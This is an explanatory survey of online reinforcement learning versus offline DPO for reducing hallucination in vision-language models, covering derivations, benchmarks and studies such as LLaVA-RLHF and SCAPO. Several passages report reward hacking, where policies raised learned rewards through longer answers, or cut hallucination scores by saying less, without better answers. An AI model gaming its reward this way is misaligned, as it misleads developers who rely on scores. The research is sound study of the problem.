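# Online reinforcement learning versus offline preference optimization for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

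## Hallucination, preference labels and the two ways to train on them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt and generates a text response. A hallucination is a statement in that response that the image does not support, and it reads as fluently as an accurate one. A common remedy is to collect pairs of responses to the same image and prompt, label the better response in each pair, and train the model on those labels. Developers do this in two main ways. In online reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a separate network learns from the pairs how to score a response, and the model then trains on the scores of responses it generates during training. In offline preference optimization, usually direct preference optimization (DPO), the model trains on the stored pairs and needs no scoring network. Researchers disagree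 about which method reduces hallucination more, and some think the algorithm matters less than where the responses came from.

### From an image to a sentence

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors called visual tokens. A connector maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the visual tokens, the prompt and the text so far. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of LLaVA, a widely used open model, in which the connector is a single linear layer between a pre-trained encoder and a language model of 7 or 13 billion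 parameters.

The language model is trained on text alone before an image encoder is attached, so it has strong expectations about which things appear together. In the Apple study *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) deliberately triggered these expectations by hiding most of an image's visual tokens from the model and having it complete a description. The reference description has a bowl of oranges in the centre of a wooden dining table, with more oranges scattered around. The model instead described a neat pile of oranges and, at the end, a single banana, which is a reasonable guess for a table with fruit on it but still a hallucination.

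Models make the same sort of guess when given the whole image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined four models' captions of photographs in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. On average, 42 to 55 per cent of the objects that a model invented were among the ten most frequent in the collection. For photographs with a dining table, 56 to 66 per cent of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear alongside dining tables.

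Li and colleagues counted only false claims about objects as hallucination. Sun and colleagues also include false claims about attributes, relations and surroundings, and this wider sense matters for most of the training work. One of their examples is a photograph of a parked motorcycle with no rider. When asked for the rider's gender, LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better training data answered that the rider was a man.

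Training on more examples of good answers may not reduce hallucination. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses. Sun and colleagues argue that some of LLaVA's examples misdescribe the image because a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them from captions and object positions. They also argue that whoever writes an example answer does not know what the model can make out in the image, so training the model to reproduce the answer also teaches it to guess. When they discarded 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the examples according to a learned score, results on their hallucination benchmarks barely changed. They suspected that the model needed to be trained on its own errors, labelled as errors, though they allowed that their score may have been too weak a filter.

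Preference labels supply that negative signal. Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers an image, a conversation and two candidate responses, and asked which response had fewer hallucinations. If the two tied, they asked which was more helpful. For the photograph of the oranges, the accurate description would be the chosen response and the one with the banana would be the rejected response.

### One objective and two losses

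Both methods treat the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to an image and a prompt. Both keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model, as a reference policy. And both aim at the same target, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took over from earlier work on language models. With an image added, it reads:

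$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(m,x)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m,x)}\big[r(m,x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y$ a response and $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of images and prompts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and the reward $r$ is a single number for how good the response is. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses generated by $\pi_\theta$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

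A learned reward is accurate only for responses that resemble its training examples. Without the penalty, the policy will find responses that the reward wrongly scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Nobody can write $r$ down, so the first route estimates it. A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, is typically a copy of the SFT model with a final layer that outputs one number. It trains on preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

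$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(m,x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(m,x,y_w)-r_\phi(m,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal scores give 50 per cent. PPO then samples responses from the policy, scores them, and moves the policy by limited steps towards responses with a higher penalized reward:

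$$r_\phi(m,x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)}$$

Each response pays for its own log-ratio, and averaged over many samples those payments add up to the KL term of the objective.

DPO removes the reward model by running the relation between reward and policy backwards. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the shared objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid m,x)=\frac{1}{Z(m,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,e^{\,r(m,x,y)/\beta}$$

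In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the logarithm of both sides, rearranged, gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(m,x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)}+\beta\log Z(m,x)$$

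The awkward term depends on the image and prompt only, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses nothing but the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is a reward that anyone can compute from the policy's own probabilities. Substituting it into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy in place of the best one, gives the DPO loss:

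$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(m,x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m,x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, one of the values that Amirloo and colleagues tried for DPO. Partway through training, the accurate description of the oranges has a log-ratio of +2, so the policy assigns it about seven times the probability that the reference policy does. The description with the banana has a log-ratio of −3, so the policy assigns it about one twentieth of the reference policy's probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of $-\log \sigma(0.5) = -\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, when the two policies were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

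The gradient is also multiplied by $\beta$ and by a weight that falls as the margin grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.38 now. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore change the policy less. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, although the policy would then be less likely to produce the good description than before training.

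Suppose that during PPO the reward model scores a sampled response 1.0, and the response's log-ratio is 4 nats. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalized reward is 1.0 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. With a $\beta$ of 0.4, which Amirloo and colleagues settled on for a close relative of PPO, the penalized reward would be −0.6, and training would push the policy away from the response.

The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels and the data cover the possible responses well enough. The dispute is about how the methods compare after a few passes over a few thousand pairs, where the derivation does not guarantee that they reach the same result.

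### When the responses are sampled, and who generated them

Writers often conflate when training responses are collected with where they come from. Online training uses responses sampled from the policy while it trains, and offline training uses a set collected beforehand. A self-generated response comes from the model in training or from its starting checkpoint, while a foreign one comes from another model or from a person.

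PPO is online, so its training responses are always self-generated. Online DPO also trains on self-generated responses. It samples pairs from the current policy, has a judge model rank them, and applies the DPO loss. Offline data may or may not be self-generated. In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference policy and has people label them, so the data is offline but self-generated. They add that in practice developers would rather reuse public data. Developers of vision-language models mostly did so, and Amirloo and colleagues note that most preference datasets do not come from the model being trained.

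In many datasets, the two responses in a pair also come from different sources. For *RLHF-V* (2023), annotators corrected the errors in a model's response, so the original is the rejected response and the corrected version is the chosen one. POVID takes a reference answer from the SFT data as the chosen response and has GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, insert errors to make the rejected one.

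| Source of pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (for the reward model) | SFT checkpoint | SFT checkpoint | offline |
| RLAIF-V | starting policy | starting policy | offline |
| *RLHF-V* | human correction of a model's response | the model's response | offline |
| POVID | reference answer from SFT data | the same answer with errors from GPT-4V | offline |
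| VLFeedback | one of 12 models, ranked by GPT-4V | one of 12 models, ranked by GPT-4V | offline |
| Online DPO | current policy | current policy | online |

Whether a response is self-generated or foreign depends on which model is being trained. The initial responses in the RLHF-V data came from a model called Muffin, so they are foreign to LLaVA, which Amirloo and colleagues trained on them. An online method cannot use only foreign responses, because samples from the current policy are self-generated by definition. An experiment that compares PPO with DPO on a borrowed dataset therefore changes both timing and origin and adds a reward model, so its result cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

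Even self-generated pairs become outdated as the policy changes during training. Yang and colleagues treat this as a minor problem. They call a response "on-policy" if its probability under the reference policy exceeds some small threshold. This is looser than the usual definition in reinforcement learning, which requires the current policy to have produced the sample. Under their definition, a human-written answer can count as on-policy if it was in the SFT data. They justify this threshold by arguing that DPO can hardly teach a response that has almost no probability under the reference policy.

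### How researchers count hallucinations

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for image captions in 2018, is the oldest of the common measures. It compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those labelled in the image. Its object-level score is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and its caption-level score is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. Li and colleagues showed how much these scores depend on the prompt's wording. When they asked for a brief description instead of a short caption, mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 to 99 words, and the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 25 to 77 per cent. The change also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model on the object-level score. A model can score well by writing short captions, even if it recognizes objects poorly.

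Object HalBench applies the idea behind CHAIR to detailed descriptions and adds a GPT model to help find the objects. *RLHF-V* calls the benchmark widely adopted. When Amirloo and colleagues read examples, they found both it and the original CHAIR noisy. The tools missed plain errors, and improvements in score depended heavily on whether the tool could detect the type of error a model made. They preferred to report recall, the share of the labelled objects that a description mentions, because a model can get a low CHAIR score by saying less.

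AMBER reports both sides. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, labelled the objects in 1,004 images, ask the model to "Describe this image", and extract the nouns with ordinary language software, without a judge model. If $R$ is the set of recognized objects in the response and $A$ the set that annotators found in the image, then

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|},\qquad \mathrm{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}$$

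The hallucination rate, Hal, is the share of responses with a CHAIR above zero. If the annotators had listed a table, a bowl, an orange, a chair and a floor in the photograph of the oranges, a description that mentioned a table, a bowl, an orange and a banana would have a CHAIR of one quarter and a coverage of three fifths. It would count as a hallucinated response.

LLaVA-1.5, the starting point for many later experiments, has a Hal of 36.4 per cent and a coverage of 51.0. Hal is harsh on long answers, since one slip condemns the whole response. GPT-4V has a higher Hal than the open model Qwen-VL, 30.7 against 23.6, even though a smaller share of the objects it mentions is wrong (4.6 per cent against 5.5) and its coverage is far higher (67.1 against 49.4). A fall in Hal therefore means little until one knows what happened to coverage. The extraction also drops any noun outside AMBER's own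 list of objects, so an invented object that is not on the list costs nothing, and neither does a wrong colour in a free description. (AMBER has a separate set of yes/no questions for attributes and relations.)

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, which uses 96 open questions instead of captions. The questions fall into eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about absent objects, and were chosen to make the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 rates each answer, and a higher average is better. The version available to them accepted only text, so it judges answers from a list of object categories and a human reference answer, without seeing the image. They tested it on answers from two models and found that it agreed with people in 94 per cent of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination.

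Later users of the judge were less satisfied with it. The *RLHF-V* experiments kept GPT-4's score for informativeness but had people judge hallucination. Amirloo and colleagues checked the wins and losses of two models by hand and disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases. In one case, a model correctly counted four people and added that they were a man, a woman and two children. The judge marked this as a hallucination because the reference answer gave only the number. In another, a model invented a side view of a backpack and the judge did not mark it as a hallucination. These results do not outright contradict the 94 per cent figure, since the second check looked at answers on which the two models differed, but those answers decide which model wins a comparison.

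Amirloo and colleagues' fix, MMHal-Bench-V, keeps the original questions and grading prompt but uses a newer judge, GPT-4o, which is also given the image. They found its scores closer to human opinion. One of their trained models scored slightly below the untrained LLaVA 1.6 under the text-only judge (2.83 against 2.95) but above it when the judge was given the image (3.10 against 2.75).

Showing the judge the image doesn't fix a weakness that Sun and colleagues acknowledged in their own benchmark, MMHal-Bench, which is that short or evasive answers can score well. For example, in a reply about a parked motorcycle, LLaVA-RLHF, which they trained with PPO, noted that the motorcycle was parked, declined to name the rider's gender, and then speculated that the rider could be a man or a woman. Sun and colleagues recommend pairing MMHal-Bench with a test of general helpfulness.

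POPE requires no judges or parsing. Li and colleagues ask questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" and count the yes and no answers. The common version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, and half of the questions are about objects that are present. They pick the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or, in the hardest setting, from objects that usually accompany what is in the picture. Prompt wording and answer length hardly matter in this format. However, Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes conflict with its own detailed description of the same image.

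POPE's labels are a bigger problem. Amirloo and colleagues found that nearly all their models stalled between 86 and 88 per cent on POPE while their other scores improved. They read 100 answers that had been marked wrong on POPE, and in up to 20 of them the official answer was itself wrong or open to dispute, in some cases over whether a truck is a car.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, then relabelled the whole set. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3 per cent were wrongly labelled and 13.8 per cent were ambiguous, compared with 1.7 and 4.3 per cent of those labelled "no". This imbalance favours models that say yes too readily, because a model loses a point for correctly denying an object wrongly labelled as present. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes 54 per cent of the time, fell from first of 17 models to tenth under the corrected labels. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which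 answered yes 44 per cent of the time, rose from twelfth to second. Training against hallucination tends to make models more cautious, so the original labels probably understate how much it helps.

Researchers still use POPE. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up models that inspect an image in several steps, reports results with both POPE's original labels and the corrected ones. Of 234 answers that were errors under the original labels when the system stopped after a single view, 137 were right under the corrected labels and 41 were removed as ambiguous.

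## The case for online reinforcement learning with a learned reward

People who favour online reinforcement learning argue that SFT teaches a model to guess. They expect training on scores for the model's own answers to teach it not to guess when it cannot make something out.

### Why supervised training teaches guessing

One MMHal-Bench question asks for the title of a book in a photograph. The title is "Proverbial Philosophy", but LLaVA answered "The Over-Soul". Suppose the photograph and its correct answer were an SFT example, and the visual encoder had too low a resolution to make out the lettering. SFT would still raise the probability of "Proverbial Philosophy", though the model has no visual evidence for those words. The model could learn from this to give a title whenever it is asked for one. Whoever wrote the answer could read the cover, so the training set has no example in which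 the answer is that the title is illegible. Sun and colleagues credit this argument to a 2023 lecture by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper.

Now suppose the model being trained writes its own answers, and each answer scores 1 for the right title, 0 for admitting that the title is illegible and −1 for a wrong title. A model that guesses right one time in ten averages −0.8 by guessing and 0 by admitting it can't read the title. A model that reads the cover correctly nine times in ten averages 0.8 by answering. Training on these scores teaches the first model to admit when it can't read the title and the second to answer, and the developer does not need to know in advance how well the model can see. Labeling is also easier, because labelers only check what the model wrote.

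Online methods also train directly on the model's current failures, whereas stored preference pairs go out of date as the policy changes. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as the attraction of online methods in *Beyond Saying Less*.

Online reinforcement learning depends on the reward scoring a wrong title below an admission of not knowing. The reward model must therefore detect that the title is wrong, which is hard when the reward is learned.

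### Building LLaVA-RLHF

LLaVA-RLHF (2023) was, as far as Sun and colleagues knew, the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before the reinforcement learning, they improved the model's supervised fine-tuning. They kept 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations, held back 60,000 for later stages, and added human-labelled data: 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this alone raised the POPE score from 76.0 to 82.7 and the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, from 38.7 to 52.1. Much of LLaVA-RLHF's lead over the original LLaVA therefore came before any reinforcement learning.

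To collect preference labels, Sun and colleagues used the SFT model to sample new versions of the last response in 10,000 held-out conversations, and crowdworkers compared them. The labels cost about $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison. The reward model started as a copy of an SFT model. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response when two tied on hallucination, so the reward model's score mixes accuracy with helpfulness. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it for future work.

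In early experiments, this reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the responses that PPO produced. A policy can then raise its score without improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking. Developers of language models had dealt with this by collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues thought that too expensive, so they gave the reward model extra text about each image. For COCO photographs this was five human-written captions, and for the multiple-choice questions it was three short explanations of the answer. In their method, Fact-RLHF, the reward model receives this text both when it trains on the comparisons and when it scores responses during PPO. If a policy adds a banana to a photograph of oranges, and none of the five captions mentions a banana, the reward model can catch the error by comparing the response with the captions.

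PPO then ran on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 held-out LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation, because later turns might already contain hallucinations from the synthetic data. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the run needed four models in memory at once:

| Model | Size | Job during PPO | Changes during PPO? |
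|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7B | generates responses | yes |
| Reference policy | 7B | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | no |
| Reward model | 13B | scores finished responses | no |
| Value model | 13B | predicts the score of a partly written response | yes |

The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so a large reward model means a large value model. To fit all four models on one GPU, Sun and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

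Sun and colleagues also added hand-written terms to the learned reward. They had noticed that RLHF tends to make answers longer, and that longer answers contain more hallucinations. The length term is the number of tokens divided by the maximum of 896, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the type of question. An answer of 224 tokens loses 2.5 points on a general question and 10 on a request for a detailed description. On a "complex reasoning" question the coefficient has the opposite sign, so the same answer gains about 0.6 points. A correct response to a question with a known answer gains 2 points, and an incorrect one gains nothing. An unfinished response loses 8 points.

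### One PPO iteration

At the start of each iteration, a frozen snapshot of the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, generates a batch of responses, and the training code stores the probability of each token.

The reward model then scores each response, and the score arrives at the last token. Every token also pays its share of the KL penalty. The reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

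$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid m,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid m,x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r_\phi(m,x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. LLaVA-RLHF kept the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout and added the hand-written terms to the final score.

The third step is to estimate the advantage of each token, which is how much better the response turned out than the value model expected at that point. PPO usually does this with generalized advantage estimation, a method with two adjustable settings. Sun and colleagues set both to 1, which reduces the formula to

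$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k-V(m,x,y_{<t})$$

Here $V$ is the value model's prediction. Suppose, ignoring the KL terms, that the value model predicts 0.6 while the policy describes a bowl of oranges. The policy then wrongly adds a banana, and the finished response scores 0.1. Every token up to and including the banana has an advantage of −0.5, so the update also makes the accurate words about the oranges less likely. After the banana, the value model lowers its prediction to 0.1, and the remaining tokens have an advantage near zero. Only averaging over many samples corrects the error, because other responses that begin the same way but leave out the banana score above 0.6 and make the words about the oranges more likely again.

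The last step updates the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the snapshot. PPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. For the banana, with an advantage of −0.5, the loss falls as $\rho_t$ drops from 1 to 0.8. Below 0.8 the term stays at −0.4 and its gradient is zero, so this sample no longer pushes the probability down. If $\rho_t$ rose to 1.3 instead, the minimum would be the unclipped value of −0.65, and the gradient would pull the probability back down. The clip therefore limits moves in the intended direction but still lets the gradient correct moves in the wrong direction.

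The value model also trains on the batch, learning to predict the rewards the responses received. The training code then discards the responses and samples new ones from the updated policy. LLaVA-RLHF trained for about 500 such iterations, or four passes over its prompts.

The clip limits how far the policy can move from its latest snapshot, and the KL penalty limits how far it can move from the reference policy. PPO needs both because several hundred small steps can add up to a large change. Some runs on vision-language models collapse even with both.

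### What LLaVA-RLHF achieved

Sun and colleagues tested hallucination with MMHal-Bench and general quality with LLaVA-Bench. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers against those of a text-only GPT-4, and 100 means that the two are equally good. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the scores were:

| Training | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
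| SFT, then plain PPO | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| SFT, then PPO with Fact-RLHF | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Plain PPO slightly improved ratings of the answers but did not reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to earn higher rewards with longer answers, and they note that automated judges may also score long answers higher. The Fact-RLHF run also used a larger reward model. Plain PPO with that model scored 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench but still 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, so the captions cannot explain most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench. They are the most likely source of the gain on MMHal-Bench, although the ablation does not separate their effect from that of the term for correct answers.

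Even on MMHal-Bench, the average score rose while the share of answers with a hallucination stayed roughly the same. This is possible because the judge gives an answer with a hallucination 0, 1 or 2 points depending on how informative it is, and an answer without one between 3 and 6. For the smaller policy, the average rose from 1.76 after SFT to 2.05 after PPO, while the share with a hallucination went from 67 to 68 per cent, or one more answer out of 96. For the 13-billion-parameter policy, the average rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55 to 57 per cent. Sun and colleagues write that their method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs", which these numbers don't support. Their abstract also claims a 60 per cent improvement on MMHal-Bench over other baselines, but the improvement over their own SFT models is about 16 per cent at the smaller size and 4 per cent at the larger.

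Some evidence suggests that PPO taught the policy to hold back. The smaller policy answered yes to 47.1 per cent of all POPE questions after SFT and 41.8 per cent after PPO, and the larger one went from 41.9 to 39.0 per cent. The guessing argument predicts this drop in claims that an object is present. Both policies lost about a point on POPE's main score, though some of that loss may come from the wrong "yes" labels that Neuhaus and Hein found in the benchmark. Results on MMHal-Bench's questions about absent objects are mixed. The smaller policy's average fell from 2.08 to 1.83, while the larger one's rose from 1.75 to 2.67. There are only 12 such questions, so either change could be noise.

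One of Sun and colleagues' examples counts against the case for online reinforcement learning. A photograph shows a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The SFT model said the photograph was taken at the Houston airport. The PPO-trained model placed it in the baggage claim area of the George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the sign gave the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present the longer answer as more helpful, but the reference answer supports nothing more specific than an airport in Houston.

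### Online training without a value model

Most recent online work on vision-language models has dropped the value model. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, points to the cost of training it alongside the policy. The usual replacement is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of work on mathematical reasoning in language models. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average as the expectation that the value model would otherwise supply. *AdaptVision* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model to take in visual tokens selectively, gives the advantage of response $i$ with reward $R_i$ as

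$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If four descriptions get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so their advantages are 1.0, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The clipped update and the KL penalty are the same as in PPO.

Developers who use GRPO often drop the learned reward too, and score responses with rules that a program can check. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) studies models that misread text in degraded images, and follows supervised training with reward functions matched to the kinds of degradation. Such rules avoid the reward hacking seen in LLaVA-RLHF, at least where a rule can determine what is true. Because these methods use rules, much of the newer evidence supports online training but not a learned reward.

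Many of these experiments measure accuracy but not hallucination. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) criticizes researchers for often treating a drop in accuracy as an implicit sign of hallucination, and claims that nobody had yet systematically studied the role of hallucination in this kind of training. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) found that GRPO beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, mainly through better perception, and that the trained model attended to the visual input more thoroughly. This fits the view that scoring a model's own answers makes it use the image. But the trained model's written reasoning was often inconsistent with its answers. In one example, it noted the running water but missed that the next step after cleaning was to turn off the tap.

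Two runs do report a hallucination score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, without any preference labels. Their reward combines five signals computed from the response itself. One measures how well the things it mentions match regions that an object detector finds in the image, and another whether each reasoning step follows from the one before. On HallBench, a test of resistance to visual and factual hallucination, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 56.0 to 59.4 and the 3-billion-parameter one from 48.3 to 51.9. The method also samples several answers at test time and re-ranks them with the same reward, so some of the gain may come from the re-ranking. The benchmark table sets the result beside the untrained models and other released ones, not beside a DPO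 run. (Zhang and colleagues call their method a form of GRPO, but their loss weights each response by its own adjusted reward and not by its standing in a group.)

The other run comes from Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), critics of the approach, who propose an offline method built on DPO in *Staying VIGILant*. For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, using accuracy on POPE as the reward. On POPE's hardest questions, the GRPO run scored 84.1, against 86.9 for their own method and 80.5 for the SFT model. GRPO was slightly ahead on a test of mathematical reasoning, 50.1 to 49.5. They also report MMHal-Bench figures of 37.5 for GRPO and 40.2 for their method, but one of their tables marks higher as better and another marks lower as better, so it is unclear which did better. The comparison is a weak test of the algorithms because the offline method trained on 120,000 preference pairs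 and the GRPO run did not.

Their objection is a good one, though. A reward for the final answer gives a policy the same credit for correctly saying there is a chair beside a dining table whether it used the image or guessed because chairs usually stand there. A yes/no question doesn't allow the policy to express doubt, so abstaining gains it nothing. The argument about guessing holds when the questions are open and the reward scores a refusal above an error. A reward on POPE answers meets neither condition.

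Long and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, two of its variants (DAPO and Dr. GRPO) and their own method, SCAPO, and scored all four against the same set of labels. They also trained several offline methods, including DPO. Their caption score is the harmonic mean of AMBER's two measures from the previous section, coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are in the image.

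| Method | AMBER captions | COCO captions | COCO captions, expanded labels | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 | 83.8 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 83.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 87.4 |

GRPO and its variants made the model's captions worse. The models hallucinated less, but mostly because they said less. In detailed descriptions, the untrained model stated 41.6 separate facts on average, the GRPO model 31.7 and the DAPO model 24.3. When Long and colleagues gave each response a single penalty based on its hallucination rate, that rate fell to 4 per cent, but coverage collapsed. A single reward per response based on the caption score increased coverage, but the hallucination rate rose to up to 17 per cent.

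As in the PPO example, all the claims in a caption share one reward, but here there is no value model to soften the effect. If a caption has ten true claims and one false one, a low reward makes the true claims less likely too. The easiest way for the policy to raise its reward is to make fewer claims. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a single overall reward per caption quickly produced high training rewards and much shorter responses, whereas rewards based on comparing individual claims kept the captions longer. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) looks at the problem by position. Hallucinations peak in the middle of a long caption, and the ending drifts into generic remarks, so its GRPO reward has separate terms for coverage, the middle, the tail and length.

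SCAPO scores each subsentence separately. Suppose a model writes "A bowl of oranges sits on a wooden table, with a single banana beside it, creating a warm atmosphere." The first part names objects that are present and scores 1. The second contains a hallucination and scores −1. The third names no object that can be checked against the labels and scores −0.1, which discourages filler. Each score becomes the advantage of that part's tokens only, with no group average and no value model, so the hallucination in the second part no longer lowers the advantage of the tokens in the first.

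This needs labels dense enough to cover most of the objects a model mentions. Long and colleagues labeled 5,000 COCO images for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. They took the kinds of object from the model's own responses and used a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to label the images, correcting its instructions until random samples of 30 images per object showed no errors. The new labels cover 5.1 of the objects mentioned in an average response, compared with 2.7 for COCO's own labels. Scoring a response then requires only looking up the labels, without a reward model.

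Most of SCAPO's large lead on captions comes from coverage. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0 to 73.2, while the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image went from 4.9 to 4.8 per cent. The better evidence of reduced hallucination is on MMHal-Bench, whose open questions are further from the training task. The share of answers with a hallucination fell there from 39.6 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of 6 answers out of 96. Long and colleagues give no MMHal-Bench result for GRPO or DPO. SCAPO's lead on AMBER's yes/no questions comes mostly from having the model write a description before it answers, rather than from the training. The untrained model scored 86.9 when it did the same, half a point below SCAPO.

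Even this comparison trains DPO and the online methods on different data. Qwen3.6-27B labelled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own responses to make the DPO pairs, while the online methods used the checked presence-and-absence labels. The labels differ in form and probably in quality, even though the same model produced the first draft of both. None of the online methods used a learned reward, so the comparison does not test LLaVA-RLHF's approach.

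## The case for offline preference optimization

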